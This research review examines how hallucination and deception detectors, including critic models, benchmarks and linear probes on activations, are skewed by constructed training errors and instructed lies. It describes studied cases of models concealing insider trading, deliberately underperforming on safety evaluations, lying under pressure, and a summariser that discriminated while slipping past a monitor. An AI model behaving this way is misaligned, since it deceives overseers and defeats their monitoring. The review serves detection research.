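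Two comparisons suggest that the inserted bugs helped. The production version of ChatGPT had more training than CriticGPT, so the team trained another model on ordinary ChatGPT data with a setup closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this model and made fewer false claims, even without the search procedure. The team also trained critics only on unaltered code, and these did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in automated evaluations by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors ranked critiques less consistently when they had no known bug to look for. If so, much of the benefit of tampering came from graders knowing which bug a critique should find.

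### Why the critics transferred better

The critics could benefit less from traces of the edit than a classifier that labels code as altered or unaltered. The classifier can succeed by recognising those traces, but a critic has to describe the bug to the person who inserted it. Traces could still help a critic locate the bug, although the instruction to keep only bugs that a critic had missed would have removed some of the obvious bugs.

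McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size, so the bugs had no trivial signature. On the 10% of examples where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they evidently used information that the classifier did not.

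CriticGPT also started with more ability than the small models in the study by Wu and colleagues. Ordinary ChatGPT already caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so training built on an existing skill. The small models could not correct errors at all before training on injected ones. A model that starts without the skill may be more likely to learn whatever separates injected errors from correct steps.

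Someone had already noticed the natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues also found them less severe and easier for people to catch than the inserted ones. By contrast, the natural errors in the multiplication and Sudoku experiments were, by design, steps that a nearly identical model had got wrong.

Results on harder problems support this interpretation. The team collected ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-competition problems, some that passed the tests and some that failed, then showed contractors one of each and asked them to pick the working one. An early critic without the search procedure gave them no significant help, and the team reports that critics could not spot the bugs. These were natural errors near the limit of the model's ability, where we would also expect failure from the results of Wu and colleagues.

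The narrow range of edits also affected the critics. McAleese and colleagues observed that CriticGPT learned not to point out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They acknowledged that inserted bugs differ considerably from natural ones and suggested training models to insert more realistic errors. Wu and colleagues made early attempts at this for their own tasks, but the mistakes were often implausible or identified as mistakes in the model's own output.

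Another approach is to collect accidental errors. *BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add features to software and kept the bugs they introduced unintentionally. A model trained to repair these bugs did 2% better than one trained on deliberately inserted bugs, with half as many training examples. Repairing a known bug is a different task from detecting one, but the result suggests that deliberate errors are less informative than accidental ones even when recognising an edit doesn't help with the task.

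No experiment has varied these factors separately. The studies also used different measures, so the size of the critics' advantage is unknown.

### A recent test on peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used the language model Qwen3-32B to alter sentences in human-written reviews of scientific papers so that the reviews misrepresented the papers. They then trained another copy of Qwen3-32B to detect the altered reviews and compared it with the same model before this training.

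The detector did about equally well when Mistral or Llama made the alterations, so Lin and colleagues conclude that it does not rely on superficial traces of editing. But this test would miss any trace that all three language models leave, such as a machine-written sentence in a human-written review.

Their test on unaltered reviews is more informative. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and found 20 that made false or unsupported claims about the paper under review. Human reviewers presumably made these mistakes, so the test covers natural errors but not those of language models. The detector caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. Nobody had edited these reviews, so the detector cannot have relied entirely on traces of machine editing.

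Most of this success came from the original model. Before training, Qwen3-32B already caught 19 of the 20 errors and wrongly flagged 29.5% of the other reviews. After training on inserted errors, it caught all 20 and raised about 85 fewer false alarms. It still raised roughly 250, so only about one warning in 14 was right. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model given instructions but no special training, caught 17 of the errors with about three false alarms.

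## How much of a hallucination detector's score comes from how its benchmark was built?

Most of the detectors in the last section did worse on natural errors than on inserted ones. A benchmark that contains only constructed errors cannot show this drop, and those errors may also contain clues that natural ones lack. HaluEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, uses false answers that Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write.

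### How HaluEval pairs its answers

Besides its 5,000 natural ChatGPT responses, HaluEval has 30,000 constructed examples, divided equally between question answering, dialogue and news summaries. For question answering, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to write a wrong answer by contradicting the background text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, or drawing a conclusion that the text doesn't support. They also told it to make the wrong answer at most about five words longer than the right one.

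A five-word allowance is large when the right answer has only one or two words. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's false answer is "Labour Party". Across the question-answering data, the most common lengths are below 25 characters for right answers and around 50 for false ones, so length is part of the edit signature.

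*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) advises against using HaluEval at all. The post also reports that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, another popular benchmark, without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new multiple-choice format.

A clue raises a detector's score only if the detector uses it. When Li and colleagues showed ChatGPT one answer at a time and asked whether it contained a hallucination, ChatGPT was right on 62.6% of the question-answering examples and 58.5% of the summaries, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody had told it that longer answers were usually false. A trained detector can learn this from the labels, so the length difference is a bigger problem for trained detectors than for prompted models.

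### A control that knows the right answer

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Most use a model's activations, while others use its output probabilities or compare several of its answers. The study tested all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B, and used four methods and two datasets for the other eleven models.

For HaluEval and three other datasets, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. A diagram in the paper shows them labeled "Correct" and "Hallucination", so a model that then processes either answer can find its label in the prompt.

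As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text-similarity score computed without access to any model. It compares the words in two texts, giving rare words more weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, while DRIFT, a probe they introduced that uses changes in activations between layers, reached 0.96.

The printed formula compares the false answer with the reference, which is the correct answer. As written, it would give both answers to a question the same score, so the AUROC would be about 0.5. The program presumably reached 0.98 by comparing each answer being tested with the reference. A correct answer then matches perfectly, and almost no false answer does.

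Such a score compares the answer with the reference, so it would separate "U.S. Highway 60" from "U.S. Highway 70", the example in ChatGPT's instructions, although nothing in the second answer suggests an edit. The 0.98 therefore shows that a detector with access to the reference can recover the labels by matching words. It is not evidence of an edit signature, which a detector could recognise from the answer alone. The difference in answer lengths is better evidence of one, because measuring length requires neither the reference nor the question.

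The leaked labels also come from how Hussain and Kantarcioglu presented HaluEval. Li and colleagues showed models a single answer, and when they added the correct one for comparison, the models did worse. Published HaluEval scores are suspect for this reason only if the prompt contained both answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also ran DRIFT on freely generated answers to HaluEval's questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute most of the original score to the artifact. But the new test both removed the labelled answers from the prompt and replaced ChatGPT's deliberate falsehoods with natural errors, which may be harder to detect. Testing DRIFT on HaluEval's own answers, one at a time, would show how much of the 0.34 drop comes from the leak.

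### Results on freely generated answers

RAGTruth consists of answers that language models wrote from retrieved documents, in which human experts then marked the errors. Its negatives are therefore natural. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including those of SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023 that uses a single layer:

| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, no model | 0.98 | not run | 0.77 |
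| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Variance of activations across ten answers | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM, which adds a prompt about truth | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between ten answers | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The leak did not help every detector, since SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table also contains the 0.78 and 0.39 shown here. Other figures also differ between their tables. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in one, 0.91 in another and 0.64 in a third, so the exact values are not very reliable.

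The two supervised probes score close to chance on RAGTruth in every reported result, but the test set is too small to rule out a weak signal. The stated split leaves 100 RAGTruth examples for testing, about 31 of them in the smaller class, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06.

The same probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu also treat as a collection of freely generated answers. But HaluBench probably doesn't contain only natural errors, so this score is weaker evidence that the probes can detect them. Patronus AI, the company that built HaluBench, has a documentation page, *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)*, that breaks down results under headings that include HaluEval and RAGTruth, which suggests that the benchmark draws on both. The benchmark's builders also made some of the false answers by altering the meaning of model responses.

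Several other results suggest that the probes may have learned something simple about the text. The text-similarity score reached 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in the paper puts it at about 0.50. After training only on HaluEval, DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench but 0.51 on RAGTruth. The size of the language model made little difference: DRIFT scored 0.90 on a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.92 on one with 70 billion. Performance also levelled off after about 20 training examples. A probe that detected real uncertainty might produce the same results, but separate scores for HaluBench's edited and natural negatives would settle the question.

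### Answer length as a detector

Length can predict errors even when nobody has edited the answers. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had two small models answer questions from three datasets, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each answer was correct. They then compared established detectors with simple measures of length. These are average AUROCs over the three datasets:

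| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds its answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much the answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (how much activations differ between answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |

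On Mistral, the length of a single answer did as well as EigenScore and better than perplexity. On Llama, it was clearly worse than all three established methods, and only length measures based on several answers came close. When a model's answers vary in length, they often differ in content too, so variation in length is more than a surface feature. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may be measuring much the same thing.

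In the data of Janiak and colleagues, naturally occurring wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. They suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Their labels may also contribute, since they counted refusals as hallucinations and a refusal tends to be longer than a correct answer of a few words. They report that false answers are longer in HaluEval too, where ChatGPT wrote them under a word limit. A detector that learned from HaluEval to rely on length could therefore catch some natural errors without checking any facts, but it would fail on a short wrong answer.

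The choice of labelling method can add further bias. Many earlier studies counted an answer as false if it had a low ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Under this rule, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently counted as false, whether or not they were accurate. When Janiak and colleagues replaced these labels with ones from GPT-4o mini, the AUROC of perplexity as a detector on Mistral's answers to one dataset fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Only the labels had changed, so they account for the whole drop. On 200 answers that people also checked, the agreement coefficient with human judgment was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE.

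### Do constructed tests rank models correctly?

A benchmark with inflated or unrealistic scores could still be useful if better models scored higher on it. Two studies compare how models rank on constructed errors with how they rank on natural ones.

Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, tested agents that trace errors in data pipelines, the programs that turn raw data into tables and reports. In one task, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier contains the previous day's exchange rates. The agent has to find that table. The team injected most of the faults but also collected real incidents. They made two comparisons, each with three models, and measured how often the agent found the cause:

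| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| First | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The order was the same on injected and real faults in both comparisons, even though the faults were very different. In the first comparison, the two sets shared no fault types. Almost all the real incidents involved faulty logic that raised no error message, while the injected faults included renamed columns and duplicate records, some of which raised errors.

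This is weak evidence that constructed tests preserve rankings. Three models fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and a much stronger model is likely to win on almost any test. In the second comparison, DeepSeek solved two of 40 real incidents and Gemini none, too small a difference to rank them. The scores themselves did not carry over, since DeepSeek scored 41.4% on injected faults but failed on nearly all the real ones. Kwok and colleagues accept that their results do not guarantee that rankings will be preserved in general. On another set of 43 tasks, mostly in large real pipelines, GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5 by only about one task.

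Injected faults also gave agents a shortcut that real incidents mostly lack. An error message can name the column at fault, which lets an agent guess the cause without tracing it. Kwok and colleagues counted a correct diagnosis as unsupported if the agent had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence. Across seven models, 75 of the 326 correct diagnoses were unsupported when the fault raised an explicit failure, compared with none of 105 when it did not.

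*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case with more models. Its benchmark, HaluCheck, contains about 42,000 pairs of genuine and altered texts or agent records in English and Chinese. Three language models from different families made the alterations, and only examples that all three rated highly were kept. The test set never includes both members of a pair, which rules out the kind of leak in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's HaluEval prompts.

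Qiu and colleagues tested 14 language models on HaluCheck and on natural hallucinations from other datasets. The models' accuracy on the two correlated at 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese text. This is good evidence that HaluCheck can separate strong general-purpose models from weak ones on text. It is weaker evidence that HaluCheck can separate models of similar ability, because the 14 models' scores on its altered English texts ranged from 54% (Qwen3 8B) to 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

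For agent records, the correlation in accuracy was only 0.17, and with 14 models it was not statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues still describe the agent results as supporting HaluCheck as a proxy, and other measures did correlate more strongly, with recall the highest at 0.87. But a model that flags almost everything has high recall on any test, so this correlation may reflect how readily models flag errors more than how well they detect them.

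They also used a language model's perplexity to check whether the alterations made the text less natural. For Chinese, the averages were almost equal: 16.74 for altered text and 16.67 for genuine text. For English, they were 12.14 and 11.05. Similar averages don't rule out detectable traces of editing. One odd name or number barely changes the perplexity of a whole passage, but a trained detector could still learn to recognise it.

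None of the 14 models had trained on HaluCheck, so they could not have learned the patterns its alterations leave. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on 5,000 of its examples at a time, the models improved on HaluCheck and on a separate Chinese test, but got worse on machine-written false answers to HaluEval's questions and on natural errors in agent records. HaluCheck's high correlations for text therefore support using it to compare general-purpose models, but not to measure the progress of a detector trained on the same kind of alterations.

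## What do deception probes learn from constructed lies?

Most of the detectors discussed so far read text. A probe reads a language model's activations, which also reflect the instructions the model received and the role it is playing. A probe can therefore pick up traces of how someone built a dataset even if the answers contain none.

### How builders make the training pairs

The simplest training sets consist of true statements and copies with one term swapped. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates that place a city in a country or translate a Spanish word. Swapping the country gives a false statement such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They made more statements by inserting "not". The researchers recorded the language model's activations while it processed these statements, but the model wrote none of them.

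The two examples in an instruction pair have different prompts but the same statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The statement follows each prompt as the model's supposed answer, and the label records only which prompt came before it. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the statements typically used are true scientific facts, so the examples labelled deceptive contain no falsehoods.

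In scripted role-play, a character has a reason either to lie or to be honest, and the probe learns to separate the two kinds of reply. Another dataset, DolusChat, pairs a truthful reply with a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so the prompt does not predict the label. It has 129,776 replies and was the largest training set that von Klinski and colleagues compared.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

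A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the vector of activations at one layer of the model, often averaged over the tokens of a reply, *w* is a vector of weights, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression chooses *w* and *b* so that 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) is close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each reply to make the probe learn from the effect of the prompt and not from whether the statement is true. For example, the probe might process "The blue whale is the" without the end of the sentence.

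Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler method that sets *w* to the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. This method offers no protection against an edit signature. In the earlier worked example, the difference is (2, −3), which gives the same weights as the rule that missed most natural negatives.

A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold. Researchers often choose one that flags 1% of a model's replies to ordinary requests. If every reply in another setting scores below that threshold, the probe will catch no lies there, even if it ranks them above the honest answers.

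### Negation and likelihood

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave early evidence that negating statements can make a truth detector fail. They rebuilt an existing detector, a small neural network that read the activations of the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After training on statements about other topics, it classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated some of the test statements, such as changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

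A score so far below chance suggests that the probes relied on a feature that goes with truth in the original statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. They may have responded to whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do even in the false sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on all the original topics, including the unnegated scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%.

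Marks and Tegmark measured one likely culprit, the probability that the language model assigns to a statement. Swapping in a wrong country usually makes a sentence improbable as well as false, so improbability is part of the edit signature. Negation reverses the relationship, because "France" is a likely way to finish "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. The table gives the correlations for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2:

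| Statements | Correlation between truth and log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 |
| The same, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| The same, negated | −0.89 |

One test of whether probes detected only probability was to train some on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on Spanish translations but did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tended to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so the activations contain information related to truth beyond plausibility. Training on statements together with their negations improved generalisation further, mostly because the probes classified other negated statements more accurately.

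The failure on negation also depends on the language model. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction from true and false statements that one is smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that how well a probe generalises depends more on the language model than on the probe. Levinstein and Herrmann's scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but their test is still useful because it distinguishes truth from a feature that usually accompanies it.

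Marks and Tegmark also tested whether adding the probes' directions to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations would make it judge false statements to be true. The direction from statements about cities and their negations, fitted by the difference in averages, moved the model's judgment 85% of the way from its usual response to a false statement to its usual response to a true one. But the direction from the text that stated no facts moved it 70% of the way, possibly because the test used Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Changing a model's judgment is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

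### What does an instruction pair teach?

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on instruction pairs and on simple role-play, then tested whether the probes detected deception by Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. They still considered it insufficient as a robust defence.

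The 1% figure does not measure how often the probe flags honest replies in situations that involve deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. According to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception. Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on harmless sarcasm, games that asked for wrong answers, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line, and the probes often raised false alarms. These false alarms show that the probes do not isolate an intention to deceive, but many of the replies contain false statements, so the test doesn't show which feature the probes use instead.

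Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent instead of content. The result fits that interpretation, but we would also expect it if the probes detected traces of the instructions. Each statement appears under both prompts, so the statements carry no information about the label, and changing them should matter little. Probes trained using instructions about jokes, role-play and other harmless behaviour clustered separately from the deception probes. This shows that the meaning of an instruction affects what a probe learns,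 but it is still hard to tell whether a probe detects an intention or the instruction to have it.

No instruction pair worked best on every dataset. The standard pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, and the best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which is optimistic, but the pairs did differ by more than noise. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

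Natarajan and colleagues give an example in which a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may have learned to treat an honest answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

### Separating the lie from the instruction

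In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a small game to show why training data may not reveal which feature a probe has learned. The prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either. With rivals, they are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for the true value and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

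Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play this game until it answered falsely in every rival case tested. A probe trained on ally cases scored 0.006 at detecting the true value in rival cases, while a probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore did not mean the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so its advantage may not come entirely from separating the two labels.

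Good results on the training distribution cannot show what a probe has learned. In another experiment, two probes that classified every new ally case correctly scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. The experiment used a simple game in which the prompt states the secret, but the same ambiguity exists in any dataset where an instruction or edit always accompanies the lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes for such a problem, using Llama 3.3 70B and the role-play data described earlier. They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt revealed the label. They then scored both the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the character's prompt.

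In a separate test of compliance, they asked for an answer to a simple sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in the wrong format and an incorrect one in the right format, so a probe that treated obedience as honesty would prefer the false answer. The table shows AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. The follow-up probe, by Cooney and colleagues, uses activations from the model's yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie?":

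| Training data | Original prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructed lies with a follow-up question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
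| The last set plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The results are consistent with some probes having relied on the prompt. Probes trained on DolusChat and the plain statements, where the prompt did not predict the label, performed about the same when both answers followed the same prompt. But this test does not show that reliance on the prompt caused the other probes' performance to fall, because a true answer placed after the character's prompt is also unlikely and goes against the instructions.

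The training data cannot be the only cause either. The two instruction-pair probes used nearly identical data, yet one fell to 0.438 and the other only to 0.824. The probes differed mainly in how the researchers fitted them, but one prompt also said "untruthful" where the other said "dishonest", and the probes may have used different layers.

The compliance test isolates a cue more clearly. All the earlier probes in the table scored below chance on it, including the two that had been stable when the prompts matched. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe on data that included examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because they designed those examples to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence that the change in training data helped.

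Other confounding cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and two related tests, but scored only 0.171 when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The wording of its follow-up question seems less important. Cooney and colleagues found a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 for "Did you lie?" and 0.79 each for asking whether the answer was honest and whether it was truthful.

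### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 on-policy lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that in one dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on instruction pairs were near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

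The hardest dataset contains questions about hazardous subjects, and the lies in it are usually false claims not to know the answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at the model's middle layer. It had an AUROC of 0.936 but detected none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

Even the 0.936 is less impressive than it looks, because most honest replies in this dataset claim to know the answer. Of the 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that flagged every denial would catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag about 7% of the honest replies. Its AUROC would be 0.916 without using any activations.

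Al Zami and colleagues found that one of their own detectors mostly detected denials rather than lies. To build it, they had the model play four dishonest characters, who knew an answer but denied knowing it, and six honest characters. The detector's direction was the difference in average activations between the two groups. It flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer. This happened because all four dishonest characters denied knowing the answer, but only three of the six honest ones did, so a denial predicted the label.

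This isolates a cue that comes from how the training data was constructed, because the honest denials contain the cue without the lie. To control for wording completely, the team selected 78 lies and 112 honest replies that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these, the three main directions based on dishonest characters scored 0.71–0.72, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733).

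The instruction-pair probe at the middle layer scored 0.779 on the same replies. A direction that contrasted questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer scored 0.793. Both had therefore learned something beyond the words of the answer. Neither result proves that the probe or the direction detected lying, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions. The results also varied by model. On Mistral Small 3.1, one of the character-based directions did beat the random ones.

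### Instructed lies and spontaneous lies

The closest comparison between constructed and natural lies comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which examined detectors for DolusChat. The headline AUROCs were 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the deceptive replies came from an added instruction to deceive, but some arose without one. The detectors scored 0.90–1.00 on instructed lies and 0.53–0.72 on spontaneous ones.

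This gap was not visible in the headline figures because spontaneous lies were rare, at 271 of 2,979 deceptive test replies for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger one. The gap is good evidence of a mismatch between constructed and natural negatives. It does not establish that a trace of the instruction is the cause, since spontaneous lies may also be subtler or less reliably labeled.

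Lies that researchers train into a model can also be hard to detect. Al Zami and colleagues note that Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie, and that these models showed evidence of believing the opposite of what they said. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models, but a language model that read their written reasoning still performed well.

### Poor transfer between kinds of lie

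A probe can also fail on a new kind of constructed lie. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading, 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm such trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

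Yoo and Skapars tested whether the activations lacked the necessary information by reducing the role-play activations to their 100 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Probes trained on the new datasets using only these components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The information was therefore present, but the role-play data had led the first probe to use it badly. For each new dataset, Yoo and Skapars found 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-play did much better, but they used labelled examples from that dataset to find them.

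They also asked a language model to describe each component from its most extreme examples and to judge whether it would generalise. Using the 19 components the model rated highest raised the score on insider-trading reports to 0.881, but the score on deliberate underperformance rose only to 0.662. The descriptions suggest that the original probe had relied on features specific to role-play. But they are not a controlled test of any particular feature, so the study shows poor transfer without establishing that an edit signature caused it. The study also used only one model and one training set.

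*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, tested whether artificial lies were the whole problem by training detectors on models' own lies. The researchers asked models questions under neutral conditions to establish what they believed, then applied pressure through threats, role-play or a user's mistaken opinion. They treated a reply as a candidate lie if it contradicted the model's earlier answer. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

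They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether the model in a conversation had lied. The detectors trained on half of the lie types. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking the original model. Combining more datasets did not improve transfer. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples.

Nobody had edited these lies, so editing cannot fully explain why the probes transferred poorly. Hopkins and colleagues found that probes transferred better between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped probes detect deliberately bad chess moves, since both involved pretending to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help them detect deception in role-play.

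The constructed prompts may still have left traces, even though the models wrote the answers themselves. In one printed example, the honest chess player's prompt describes it as highly skilled, while the dishonest player's prompt says it will be deleted if its rating rises too far. In another, the question before the lie has a star beside the wrong option, while the question before the honest answer has no star. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could learn to recognise the change of context. They did not compare detectors trained on edited and unedited versions of the same lies, so their study cannot show how much editing would add to the problem.

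*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also found that probes trained on one type of lie transferred poorly. It tested seven kinds of probe, and the choice of lies in the training data substantially changed what they detected. More complex probes outperformed linear ones only in some cases.

A larger and more varied set of constructed lies may work better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on 163,016 conversations detect sabotage effectively. The conversations come from 28 families of data, and the builders made 76% of them synthetically from existing datasets. This result is a reason not to dismiss constructed lies, but it does not show whether variety, scale or something else made the probes effective.

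### Labels that depend on belief and intent

Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with access to the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. In the setting that tested whether models favoured their own earlier statements, 46% changed. Some apparent lies were probably random changes of answer. Bad labels could explain part of the poor transfer, but the detectors scored 0.95 on familiar types, so they could at least predict the labels within a setting.

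Smith and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than careless labelling. They distinguish *strategic deception*, in which a system acts because of the belief it expects to create in someone else, from a reflex that misleads. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise be producing a learned response without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

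In one example, a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model. Training rewarded the summariser for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It began to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. This could be a plan to conceal discrimination or just a habit of writing critically about some groups. To tell which, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

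Role-play is similarly ambiguous, since a model that plays a liar may only be following instructions. Smith and colleagues doubt that any of the proposed workarounds would be enough on its own. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are reasonable for current models but may not be for future ones. A detector trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but confirming this would require reliable examples of it.

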